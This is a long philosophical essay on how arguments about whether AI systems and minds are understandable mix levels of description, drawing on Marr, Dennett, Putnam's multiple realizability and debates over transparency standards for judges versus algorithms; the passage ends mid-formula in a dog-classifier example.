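# Level-of-description mismatches in arguments about whether AI systems are understandable

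## Levels of description and how an argument can mix them

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system, and each level leaves out details that others include. A physicist can describe the gas in a bottle by its temperature and pressure, or by the positions and speeds of its particles, and both descriptions can be true at once. Computers, brains and the artificial neural networks behind current AI systems can also be described at different levels. For example, a programmer can describe a chess program by the goal of the game, by the steps of its search, or by the voltages in the chips that run it. Arguments about whether anyone understands AI systems, or understands them well enough to call them safe, depend heavily on which level the speaker has in mind, and speakers often switch levels without noticing.

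Two familiar claims contain such a switch. People who say "We can ask a judge for reasons, but a network is only numbers" describe the judge by considerations and arguments, and the network by the contents of a computer file. A description of the judge in the network's terms would be a list of neurons and their connections, and a litigant would learn no more from that list than from the file. People who say "The brain is a black box too" start at the level of neurons, where people and networks are both hard to read, and usually conclude that since people trust one another, they may as well trust the machine. But people base their trust in one another on reasons, conduct and reputation, not on knowledge of neurons.

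Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave an answer of this kind to a conference in Geneva in May 2024, when the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked whether failing to understand a model was an argument against releasing more powerful ones. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level", yet people can ask Thompson to explain a belief, and added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems is very well characterized. The answer moves from neurons to reasons to behaviour in a few sentences. Altman said openly, and correctly, that there are ways to understand a system other than neuron by neuron. It remains an open question whether a record of a model's behaviour can substitute for explanations like Thompson's.

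### Marr's cash register

The best-known scheme for keeping such descriptions apart comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. He explained it with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982).

The computational level covers what a device does and why. Marr's example is a cash register, which adds. He explains why it adds rather than multiplies by listing what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for them in two piles makes no difference, and a refund cancels a purchase. These conditions don't quite define addition, though Marr calls it a theorem that they do. Arithmetic on a twelve-hour clock face, where 11 + 2 = 1, also meets all four. Ruling it out takes a further condition, for instance that one more item priced at a penny raises the bill by a penny, which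 fails whenever the clock wraps round. The slip is small, but it shows that even a cash register's task takes some care to specify exactly.

The algorithmic level describes which symbols the device uses for numbers and which steps turn the inputs into the output. A register can use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. It can also use binary, where thirty-seven is 100101, and carry when a sum exceeds 1. The choice of symbols can make an operation harder. Multiplication is so awkward in Roman numerals that Marr thought they were part of the reason Rome failed to develop mathematics.

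The implementation level covers the physical parts. In *Marr's Three Levels* (1991), the philosopher Ron McClamrock mentions two ways to build the digits, as positions on a metal wheel with ten notches or as electrical states in logic circuits. A child may follow the same procedure as the register using a pencil instead of wheels or wires. Marr was also fond of an unbeatable tic-tac-toe computer that two programmers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

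Many procedures can perform the same task, and many kinds of hardware can run the same procedure. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Marr therefore described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", and concluded that an explanation has to be at the same level as the thing it explains. For example, the afterimage people see after looking at a light bulb comes mainly from physical mechanisms, so a theory of what vision is for would not help much to explain it.

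Marr used the same idea to rebut the argument that a computer cannot do what a brain does because brains work in parallel and computers work one step at a time. He answered that parallel and serial processing differ in algorithm, and that a programmer can rewrite any parallel algorithm as a serial one. The argument drew a conclusion about which tasks are possible from a premise about procedure. Marr's answer holds for what a machine can compute, but a serial version may be far slower, and speed is part of the task for an animal that has to see a predator in time.

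### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had drawn related distinctions a decade earlier in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which imagines someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. A player who knows the program can follow its instructions to predict the move, assuming that nothing breaks. Dennett called this the design stance. From the physical stance, the player would trace the input energies through the machine until it printed a move. Dennett thought this a "pointless and herculean labor", although only the physical stance allows anyone to predict a malfunction. Neither stance is much use against a good program, and Dennett wrote that the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. The player's best hope is to assume that the machine will make the most rational move, given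 its goals and information. This is the intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A player can take this stance without believing that the computer really has beliefs. Predictions from this stance fail where the program's design is less than rational.

The two schemes overlap, but their levels don't correspond exactly. Marr described the parts of a complete explanation, and held that nobody fully understands an information-processing device until they can describe it at all three levels. Dennett described strategies of prediction, which people choose to suit the job. In his example, the machine's opponent takes the intentional stance, the person redesigning the machine takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance.

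Marr and Dennett also draw the boundaries between levels in different places. An engineer who treats a transistor as a working switch takes the design stance, because the prediction rests on the transistor's function, but in Marr's scheme transistors belong to implementation. Dennett allows design-stance predictions at several degrees of abstraction, from "strategy-generators" through multipliers down to switches, so the design stance covers both the procedure and a good part of the hardware. Marr's computational level and Dennett's intentional stance both begin with what would serve a goal, but the intentional stance also takes into account what the system believes or has information about. A prediction about the chess computer may depend on whether it has information about the opponent's weakness for trading knights for bishops, while a theory of the cash register doesn't need to include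 beliefs.

Someone who asks a judge for reasons takes the intentional stance, because the question makes sense only if the judge has aims and information and acts on them. People take the same stance when they ask a chatbot why it gave an answer.

### What a network is made of, and what makes it opaque

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a stored number, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome on. The stored numbers are called weights, and the numbers that the units compute while handling one input are called activations. Developers choose the general architecture, the learning procedure and the data, but usually not the weights, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. Training sets the weights, and a large language model has billions of them. A feature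 is a pattern of activations that stands for something. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researcher Chris Olah gives car detectors, curve detectors and edge detectors as examples from networks that process images. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carries out a step, as when several edge detectors feed a curve detector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the features and circuits that produce it.

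Researchers disagree about where the parts of a neural network belong in Marr's scheme. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts units, weights and circuits at the implementation level, alongside the neurons of a brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts the network's architecture and learning procedure at the algorithmic level and reserves the implementation level for software and chips. The placement by Ku and colleagues is more useful for comparisons with humans, since the weights are what people mean when they call a network "only numbers". Circuits are hard to assign to a single level under either placement, because a full description of a circuit includes both its components and the step they carry out.

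Zednik builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the elements the person could cite to explain what the system does, and they differ with the person and the question. Suppose a bank uses a trained system to score loan applicants. The teller needs to know the format for entering a date of birth. The loan officer needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk, and a regulator needs to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. The engineer who has to correct that association needs to know about the system's internal variables. None of them could learn what they need from a printout of the weights alone.

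So opacity is a person's inability to know what they need to know about how a system works, and it depends on the person, the question and the level of description. It usually comes from practical limits on time, money and computing power, and better tools can reduce it. It also has different causes. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between systems that are closed to outsiders because a company owns them and systems that are too complex for any human to comprehend. Publishing a system's weights would end the secrecy but would not make the system less complex.

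### Three faults and a test

With these terms it is possible to set out what the popular arguments compare.

| | Reasons | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Minds | The considerations a person gives, or that other people attribute to the person | Neurons, their connections and their activity |
| Networks | The considerations a model writes out, or the aims and beliefs that users attribute to it | Weights, activations and the circuits they form |

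The table has no column for procedure, Marr's middle level, because the popular arguments seldom mention it, although much of the research on both brains and networks is almost entirely about it.

A diagonal comparison sets one side's reasons against the other side's machinery, which makes the two look more different than the evidence warrants. The claim about the judge is the standard example. The opposite comparison is just as easy to make. Someone impressed by a chatbot's fluent account of its own answer can compare that account with brain tissue and conclude that the chatbot is more transparent than the brain.

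An argument can make a mind and a neural network look alike by comparing only their mechanisms or only the reasons they give. For example, some argue that the two are equally mysterious because nobody can read a brain or a set of weights. Even if that's true, it doesn't show whether the reasons people give and the reasons models write out predict their behavior equally well. Comparing only the reasons can also mislead, as when someone takes two equally fluent explanations as proof that equally reliable processes produced them.

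The access fault is inferring understanding at one level from access at another. Someone who can read every weight concludes that they understand the network, or that anyone could who took the trouble. Zednik observes that developers typically do have access to the values of the weights and are often the first to call for further explanation. The reverse inference also fails, because a person who cannot make sense of the weights may still understand something about the network. Ku and colleagues describe an example from earlier work by McCoy and colleagues, who started from the task on which developers train language models, predicting the next piece of text. They did not need to read any weights to predict that a model trained for that task would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even where frequency ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4's results matched the prediction.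 When it had to count the letters in a list, its accuracy was 97 per cent when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29. When it decoded a simple cipher, it got 51 per cent right when the message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these figures do not describe its successors.

All three faults are level mismatches, in which an argument compares two things at different levels, or changes level between premise and conclusion, without justifying the change. An argument can also mismatch grain, which is how finely a description separates cases. A description that records only that a judge applied the statute and one that follows a model's answer line by line both concern reasons, but they differ in grain. The test for a mismatch is to name the level on each side, match the two sides in level and grain, and check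 whether the conclusion still holds.

The test gives a different answer about the judge for each column. Matching on machinery reverses the contrast, since a developer can read every weight in a network and nobody can read every synapse in a judge. Matching on reasons doesn't settle the question, because a language model will also give reasons when asked. The judge keeps the advantage only if a judge's reasons are better evidence of what produced the decision, or if the office brings duties to explain that a model does not have, and lawyers and ethicists dispute both points. The brain argument fairly compares neurons with weights, and its conclusion that both are hard to read holds. But it doesn't follow that people should trust a network as they trust each other. To support that, the argument would have to compare reasons and conduct, and people have thousands of years of experience with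 one another but only a few with language models.

### The case against Marr's levels

The test borrows from Marr's three levels of analysis, which some neuroscientists and philosophers would like to abandon. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, describes losing faith in the levels after growing up revering them. One of Pillow's complaints is that Marr favours the computational level and tells researchers to begin there. Starting from the task has worked for easy problems, such as how an animal locates a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. But in object recognition, Marr's own proposals turned out to be dead ends, and learning algorithms with large datasets overtook them. This is a serious objection to Marr's advice on how to do research, but a much weaker one to using levels to check an argument, where it does not matter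 which level anyone studied first.

A computer science course can set the problem of sorting a list and compare several procedures for doing it without mentioning the chips. Pillow's deeper point is that it is far from obvious that anyone can separate the levels like this in a brain, or should want to. Pillow quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon's remark that Marr must be wrong if "the connection is the computation", and adds that in deep learning, too, what a network can do often depends on its architecture and training rule.

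A trained network is an in-between case. The same weights give nearly the same outputs on different kinds of chip, so the network is separable from its hardware, as Pillow grants that digital computers are. It is much less clear that the network's procedure is separable from its weights, because no programmer wrote the procedure first and then encoded it, and there may be no tidy procedure to find.

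Pillow also finds the list of levels arbitrary. A recurrent neural network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, could belong to any of the three levels, depending on how a researcher frames the problem. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed four levels in 1976, and Poggio later arrived at seven. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, splits the implementation level into intrinsic causal structure, the functions of an organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment. It is hard to believe that nature has exactly three levels when there are so many different lists.

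Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, traces Marr's three levels to engineering. Marr explains all three with machines before turning to the nervous system, and Chirimuuta thinks this is no accident. The levels follow the order in which engineers decide what a device should do, how it should do it, and what to build it from, as Dennett noted in 1995. Treating the brain as if someone had designed it that way simplifies research, because researchers can study the upper levels and leave the overwhelming detail of the cells for later. This strategy is safe only if the brain consists of fairly self-contained parts. But evolution modifies old parts and reuses them for new purposes, so signals in living tissue cross levels that an engineer would have kept separate. Scientists long thought that glial cells, which do not fire as neurons do, were merely a support system, but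 Chirimuuta reports that this no longer appears to be the case.

Comparing brains with machines was helpful because people understood the machines. Chirimuuta notes that trained deep networks lack the transparency of devices designed step by step, so even if a network resembles a brain more closely than a cash register does, it may be less help in explaining the brain. By the same reasoning, a network does not necessarily have cleanly separated levels of description just because it runs on a computer.

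Defenders of levels have made some concessions. Lengyel (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, defends the scheme's value against Pillow, but levels can be useful without being independent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers who explain the mind by its mechanisms now regard levels as different abstractions from a single integrated model rather than as separate layers. Cooper and Peebles (2017), in *On the relation between Marr's levels*, argue against requiring each level to implement the one above it exactly, because this forces lower-level concerns into the computational level and removes each level's distinct role. McClamrock had already suggested that Marr's levels are three kinds of question. A computer may run programs on top of one another in several layers, and at every layer we can ask what the structure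 is, what its parts contribute to the whole, and how something further down carries out the basic operations. We then have to investigate how many layers a given system has. Chirimuuta similarly concludes that researchers may keep their simplifications as long as they claim only modest usefulness for them and do not infer that brains are computers.

The matching test requires less than any of these positions. The vocabularies must differ, and the conclusion must depend on which one the speaker uses. The test allows the facts in one column of the table to depend on those in the other, and they do. A stroke can change the reasons a person is able to give, and an edit to the weights can change what a model writes. An argument may therefore move from machinery to reasons if it explains how they are connected. Marr sketched such a connection for the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent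 cube that seems to flip back and forth as one looks at it. A neural network with two stable states would explain why perception flips, but an explanation of what it flips between must mention the two solid shapes that the drawing could depict.

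## Hunger in humans and octopuses: comparing minds coarsely and brains finely

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether a person and an octopus can share a mental state when their brains are so different. The dispute began with the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, just as the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules. The best-known objection comes from Hilary Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* (1967). With hunger as the example, it has four steps:

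1. If hunger is a type of brain state, every hungry animal must have a brain in that one physical and chemical state.
2. Humans and octopuses both get hungry.
3. Their brains are so different that the state that goes with hunger in one is almost certainly not the state that goes with hunger in the other.
4. So hunger is not a type of brain state.

The third step is a prediction. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that at least one psychological state would have different physical bases in different species. One such state would be enough to refute identity theory, because identity theorists make their claim about every psychological state. Putnam also mentioned some evidence against his prediction. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet have nearly identical structures. Evolution might likewise always arrive at the same physical basis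 for pain, but Putnam considered that an ambitious hypothesis.

Putnam proposed that mental states are functional states. A functional description lists the states a system can be in and gives the probability that each input will move it from one state to another or produce some behavior. It leaves out what the states are made of. On this view, an octopus is hungry if it is in a state that plays roughly the role hunger plays in people.

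Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to the sciences above physics. His example from economics was Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but it may involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a check. A physical description that covered all these exchanges would be a long list joined by "or", and such a list is unlikely to appear in any law of physics. Fodor suspected that psychology relates to neurology much as economics relates to physics. If so, psychologists need their own categories however good neuroscience becomes, which philosophers call the autonomy of psychology.

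Fodor's paper doesn't support the further conclusion, drawn by many people, that facts about the brain tell us little about the mind. Fodor wrote that the point of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms behind the laws of the higher sciences, and expected the lower sciences to explain the exceptions to those laws. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, use chess to separate the two conclusions. A pawn can be a piece of plastic, an icon on a screen or a coconut on the sand, so nobody can define a pawn physically. A player who knows the rules can ignore the material, but someone who has to work out the rules by watching can learn a good deal from it, for instance by noticing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape. Psychologists are in the observer's position, since nobody has given them the rules.

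### The change of grain

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, traced the appeal of Putnam's argument to a change of grain between the second step and the third. Human and octopus hunger count as the same state because both animals look for food, which is a coarse description. The brain states count as different because their chemistry or wiring differs, which is a fine one. Either side can be coarse or fine, which gives four possible comparisons:

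| | Brains described coarsely | Brains described finely |
|---|---|---|
| Minds described coarsely | Same hunger, same kind of brain activity | Same hunger, different brain states |
| Minds described finely | Different hungers, same kind of brain activity | Different hungers, different brain states |

Putnam compares minds coarsely and brains finely. The reverse would be equally uneven, and would make it look as though a single brain state could produce many mental states. Bechtel and Mundale argue that when both are described in equal detail, mental states and brain states mostly match one to one. An octopus looks for different foods from a person, in a different way and under different conditions, so a psychologist who describes hunger in that much detail will find two kinds of hunger, one for each kind of brain.

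Putnam's text supports the part of this diagnosis about minds. Putnam wrote that we judge animals to be hungry by their behavior, and that we expect hunger to work similarly across species only within "wide and ill-defined limits". Putnam defended comparing brains finely on the grounds that identity theorists had only ever mentioned physical and chemical states, and that a theory allowing other kinds of brain state would be empty until somebody specified them. Bechtel and Mundale did specify another kind. They called the philosophers' brain state "something of a philosopher's fiction" and replaced it with activity in the same part of the brain or the same group of parts, which is closer to what neuroscientists compare.

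The journal version of the paper, also called *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), gives equal weight to a second mistake, ignoring the purpose of a comparison. It makes little sense to ask whether two things are the same without saying in what respect. A biologist studying which animals look for food when they run short can treat human and octopus hunger as one state, but a drug company needs to distinguish them if it wants to know whether an appetite suppressant tested on octopuses would work in people.

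The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro made a similar point with corkscrews, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts. A steel corkscrew and an aluminum one differ physically, but the difference does not affect how they pull corks, so Shapiro does not count them as two realizations of a corkscrew.

### What the brain maps show

Bechtel and Mundale's evidence comes from how neuroscientists map the brain. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas by their cell types and the thickness of their layers. He studied 55 species from eleven orders of mammals and gave areas that seemed to correspond the same number in each species. His criteria were anatomical, but he wrote that the ultimate goal was a theory of function.

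Later maps are much finer. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David van Essen distinguished 32 areas in the visual cortex of the macaque monkey, where Brodmann had marked mainly three. Cell structure distinguished only a minority of them. The orderly way an area represents the visual field helped to identify about half, and its connections with other areas helped to identify nearly all. Both matter to what an area does, so Bechtel and Mundale conclude that neuroscientists sort brain states partly by function, whereas Putnam's argument seems to require sorting them independently of function.

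Bechtel and Mundale also show how much psychology has gained from this work. Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used the effects of brain damage in monkeys to propose that one pathway processes what an object is and another processes where it is. Bechtel and Mundale doubt that anyone would have proposed this division from behavior alone. The division was a useful start but too simple, because about a third of the possible connections between the 32 areas exist and many signals pass between the two pathways. Researchers also routinely average brain scans across many people, and these averages should show very little if brains varied as much as the philosophers supposed.

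All this is strong evidence that psychologists can't ignore the brain, but much weaker evidence against multiple realizability. In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett reconstruct the argument against multiple realizability. If different neural states could realize the same mental state, neuroscience could not constrain psychology. Neuroscience does constrain psychology, so different neural states do not realize the same mental state. The first premise is false, as the chess example shows. Aizawa and Gillett add that the parts of a system must together produce whatever the whole can do, so a well-tested theory of the parts limits what researchers can reasonably believe about the whole, and vice versa.

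The choice of animals is another weakness. In *Testing Multiple Realizability* (2002), Sungsu Kim objects that Bechtel and Mundale rely on homologous brain structures, which different species inherited from a common ancestor. The relevant evidence would come from homoplasious traits, which resemble each other although they evolved separately. This objection seems right, because Brodmann's 55 species were all mammals with the same inherited basic brain. Finding that similar areas do similar jobs in monkeys and people doesn't tell us whether a very different brain could do those jobs. Studying octopuses might tell us, but the evidence doesn't include them.

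### The octopus eye again

The philosopher Mark Couch defended Bechtel and Mundale in 2004 by comparing octopus and primate eyes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Couch holds that anyone who claims a case of multiple realization has to show that the physical states are of different types and that the functions are of the same type. Octopus and primate eyes clearly differ physically, with different pigments, different retinas and different ways of focusing light. But they also respond to different stimuli and have different reaction times, so Couch concludes that their functions are similar but not the same.

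Putnam called the eyes of octopuses and mammals virtually identical, while Couch found differences in both structure and function. Each description is fair at its own level of detail. Couch also reports that when scientists discover a physical difference, they typically look for a matching functional one, which suggests that how to sort mental states is an empirical question, not one to settle by intuition.

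Couch's reply deals with eyes, but it is hard to say where its reasoning should stop. Anyone who looks closely enough will find some functional difference between two animals, or between two people. If all such differences count, no two creatures ever share a mental state. Fodor had described this problem in 1974, using money as his example. If economists recognized a separate kind of money for each physical form it takes, their laws would have no exceptions, but only because there would be no general laws left. Gresham's law would become a long list of what happens with shells, paper and checks.

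Shapiro answers that systems with truly different workings share only "numbingly dull" laws, such as the law that all mousetraps catch mice. This seems to be the central point of the dispute. If hungry animals of every kind take greater risks to get food, for example, then coarse-grained hunger is a useful category, and a psychologist who splits it loses that generalization. But if hungry animals have nothing in common except that they look for food, human and octopus hunger belong to the same category mainly because English has one word for both.

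In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, Polger and Shapiro hold that multiple realization is supposed to be incompatible with theories that identify the mind with the brain, so they set a strict standard for it. Two systems must be "differently the same", meaning that the features by which the lower science separates them are among those by which the higher science groups them together. Two eyes with different light-sensitive chemicals fail the test because they do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely and respond to different ranges of light when described finely. Polger and Shapiro conclude that genuine cases are fairly rare. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* applies a version of their standard and finds that such cases are less scarce than they suggest.

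### Whether two vocabularies can share a grain

Everyone in this debate can say what it means to describe a mental state more finely. For example, vision includes color vision, which includes color vision based on three types of receptor. In a 2007 blog post, *What is "the grain problem"?*, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa asks what the matching series for the brain would be. Brain cells include neurons, and neurons include pyramidal cells, but nobody thinks these steps correspond to those from vision to color vision.

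In reply to the post, Brandon Towl suggested that a coarse brain state might be an abstract property of a whole network, such as a statistical pattern that stays stable while the positions and connections of individual neurons vary. Pete Mandik, a former student of Bechtel's, offered a series that starts with all neural processing after the retina, narrows to one stream of visual processing and then to a single area called V4. These three levels could match seeing, recognizing objects by sight and recognizing them by color. Aizawa answered that the series has to run from a category broad enough to cover both people and octopuses to one narrow enough to single out one person's hunger at one moment. Mandik's series consists of parts of a brain like ours, so it has no category that also covers octopuses.

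Even within one species, it is unclear how fine a description of the brain corresponds to seeing. Aizawa's *Brain lesions and multiple realization* points out that a function can depend on the same brain region in everyone and still have many realizations, because neurons may form that region in many ways. Aizawa and Gillett give evidence from V1, an early visual area in the cortex. Its neurons respond to lines at particular angles, and the arrangement of those angles varies among animals of the same species. In adult animals, a small percentage of the spines on which neurons receive signals appear or disappear over a few months. Aizawa and Gillett concede that neuroscientists have not yet connected such variations to what the neurons contribute to any particular cognitive ability. Their case needs that connection, because without it the variations could be as irrelevant as whether the corkscrews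 are steel or aluminum.

Experimenters have also produced a much larger difference between brains by redirecting the visual inputs of ferret embryos to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, though not as well as normal ferrets. This counts as a second realization of sight if we ask only whether the animals can see, but Shapiro asks how well they see and finds that the difference in their brains explains only a difference in their vision.

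John Zerilli argues in *Multiple realization and the commensurability of taxonomies* (2019) that nobody can follow Bechtel and Mundale's rule as they state it, and that it misleadingly seems to guarantee that mental states and brain states will match. Their text gives his suspicion some support. Bechtel and Mundale write that when different brain activity seems to make no mental difference, the usual reason is that someone has not described the mental state finely enough. That may often be true, but without an independent way to measure grain, a defender of the identity theory can say it about every counterexample, and then no evidence could count against the theory. Zerilli thinks the debate needs a principled way to decide which differences between individual cases matter, and he reads Shapiro's work as an attempt to supply one.

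In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues against Putnam's bet without relying on the need to compare minds and brains at the same level of detail. Cao argues that a function limits what can perform it, and that the brain's functions are far more demanding than a corkscrew's. Neurons send electrical signals, but brains also use diffusing gases such as nitric oxide, and star-shaped glial cells help regulate the connections between neurons. How the brain handles energy is also inseparable from how it handles information. A device that copied only the electrical signals would leave out part of what the brain does, and one that copied the rest as well might have to be a lot like a brain.

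Cao also identifies a common error about problem solving. The same answer can be spoken by a person or displayed on a screen. This shows that the output can take several forms, but not that different processes can produce it. The error is to conclude from it that many kinds of system must be able to realize problem solving.

Only the part of Bechtel and Mundale's rule about purpose survives. Someone who compares two systems should first say what the comparison is for, and then count a difference between their parts only if it affects something that matters for that purpose. The same condition applies to similarities, so two animals share a mental state, for a given purpose, only if the relevant conclusions about one also hold for the other. The matching test for arguments about judges and networks needs the same amendment. Two accounts of a judge's reasons are easy to match because they share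 a grain, but reasons and neurons have no common scale, so the purpose has to determine how much detail each side needs.

By this standard, Putnam's argument is unproven rather than refuted. If the purpose is to predict when animals will look for food, the second step is fair. The third step then needs evidence that octopus and human brains produce food-seeking in relevantly different ways, and Putnam argued only that a match is unlikely in general.

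### Deep learning as new evidence

Putnam's supporters once had only imaginary robots and Martians as examples of minds without brains. McGrath and Russin argue that deep neural networks are now the most plausible artificial realizations of human mental capacities, and cite networks that recognize speech and music, process language and track moving objects. Bechtel and Mundale compared only brains, and could say that animals that share a mental state also share a type of brain area. To say the same of a network, they would have to define brain areas purely by function. The prefrontal cortex, for example, would be whatever carries out planning and control, whether in a brain or a network. McGrath and Russin call this a pyrrhic victory for the identity theory, because a "brain state" would then be the kind of abstract functional state Putnam had in mind.

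The networks are an imperfect test, however, because Kim's objection requires similarities that arose independently. Engineers took inspiration for vision networks from the layered organization of the brain's visual system, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so a network's resemblance to a person may come partly from these human sources. McGrath and Russin also say that showing that any specific network realizes a human capacity will take more detailed work. Even networks trained on the same arithmetic task may not share a circuit with each other.

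Cao accepts that some networks are relatively successful alternative realizations of narrow capacities, such as particular visual or auditory tasks, but has doubts about whole minds, where many more of the brain's functions matter at once. Cao also thinks these successes support the point about constraint, because demanding tasks seem to restrict which network designs will work.

Whether a network and a person share even a narrow capacity depends on why someone is asking. GPT-4 and a schoolchild share the capacity to count letters if the question is only whether a machine can do it. They don't share it for someone who has to rely on the count, because GPT-4, unlike the child, counted much worse when the answer was a less common number.

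## Judges and algorithms: is there a double standard of transparency?

Courts, banks and employers use software to help decide who gets parole, a loan or a job interview. People can usually expect reasons when a judge makes such a decision, but when software makes it, many engineers and legislators also want an account of how the software works inside. John Zerilli, the critic of Bechtel and Mundale's rule, and his coauthors Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued in 2019 that this demand is a double standard.

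### Reasons for people, innards for machines

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) illustrate how people explain decisions with the example of Mary, who stays home on a Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. The explanation consists of beliefs and desires, so it comes from the intentional stance. A catalogue of Mary's brain states would be useless to her friends, even if somebody could compile it. A judge's reasons have the same form, although they involve more beliefs, which concern statutes and evidence. A judge may say how much weight a past conviction carried, but that doesn't describe the brain process that set the weight, and psychologists have found that people often misreport such processes. Appeal courts also leave much of this unexamined. For instance, they are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

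Many proposals for explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, aim to reveal a system's "innards". In draft recommendations, the engineers' association IEEE refers to illuminating the cognitive processes behind a conclusion. In 2018 a House of Lords committee rejected the use of any AI system that would substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if that meant delaying the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues interpret this as a demand for machinery that regulators can inspect, and point out that no human decision-maker could meet that standard.

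Although they don't use the term, Zerilli and colleagues accuse their opponents of a level mismatch, because the opponents compare a judge's reasons with a network's machinery. Zerilli and colleagues compare judges and networks at the same level. At the level of machinery, the brain is largely a black box as well. At the level of reasons, they think software can already supply something close to what judges supply, and that this should normally be enough.

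They illustrate this with car insurance. An insurer that uses a predictive model might tell a driver that long experience lowered the predicted risk of an accident and that trips at night raised it. The insurer might add that the driver would have qualified for the cheapest rate if 10 per cent or less of their driving had been at night. Other explanations compare the driver with a previous customer or give statistics about similar drivers. They think people most want to know how much weight each factor carried. They mean weight in the everyday sense, as when a judge gives weight to remorse, not the stored numbers that make up a network.

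These explanations may not come from the intentional stance. The statement about night driving describes how an output depends on an input, and one can make it without attributing a belief to the model. Zerilli (2022) later accepted in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation without beliefs or desires could work just as well, as long as it is brief and predicts what the system will do.

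The 2019 paper also considers reasons for treating machines more strictly. Zerilli and colleagues want the standard to depend on the stakes and not on who decides, since a supreme court's decisions can affect millions of people just as an algorithm's can. Members of human committees have to justify themselves to one another, but a justification can persuade people without informing them. In one experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added that they had to make copies. If AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified, because there would be little point in using it otherwise.

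### A faulty sensor and a dog classifier

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard for some decisions. They begin with the Lion Air crash of October 2018 (they give the year as 2017), which killed 189 people. Software on the aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, adjusted the angle of the nose and relied heavily on a single sensor. When that sensor failed and sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This description is correct, but it leaves out the fact that matters most for preventing another crash, which is that one failed sensor could bring down the aircraft. Many different designs could have led to the same false belief, so investigators have to take the design stance to find out what was wrong with this one.

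Günther and Kasirzadeh recognize that people malfunction too. When a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, we explain the swearing by the disorder, not by a desire to insult. If design explanations matter for both people and machines, the case for a double standard seems to disappear again. But they defend the double standard on practical grounds. Engineers can often describe an algorithm's design, whereas neuroscientists can't yet explain how a brain's wiring produces a particular intention. Engineers can also change an algorithm far more easily than anyone can change a brain, which makes people more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do. Both sides of the debate agree that decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. People should therefore demand more transparency from software by default wherever more is feasible, although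 they might waive the demand if it would keep a valuable but opaque system out of use.

The crash shows that the intentional stance isn't enough for every purpose. But Zerilli and colleagues were mainly concerned with telling people why a decision went against them, and a rejected borrower asks a different question from an accident investigator. When a human pilot makes a mistake, investigators also look beyond the pilot's reasons and ask about fatigue, training and the instruments. The aircraft also ran conventional control software, which engineers had written and could read. The developers of a neural network can fully describe its architecture and training and still be unable to say why it turned down a particular applicant.

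The other reply from Günther and Kasirzadeh deals with networks that may have no reasons anyone could attribute to them. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures. It has 1,200 inputs, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each giving the color of one pixel, and one of the quantities that settles its answer is

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

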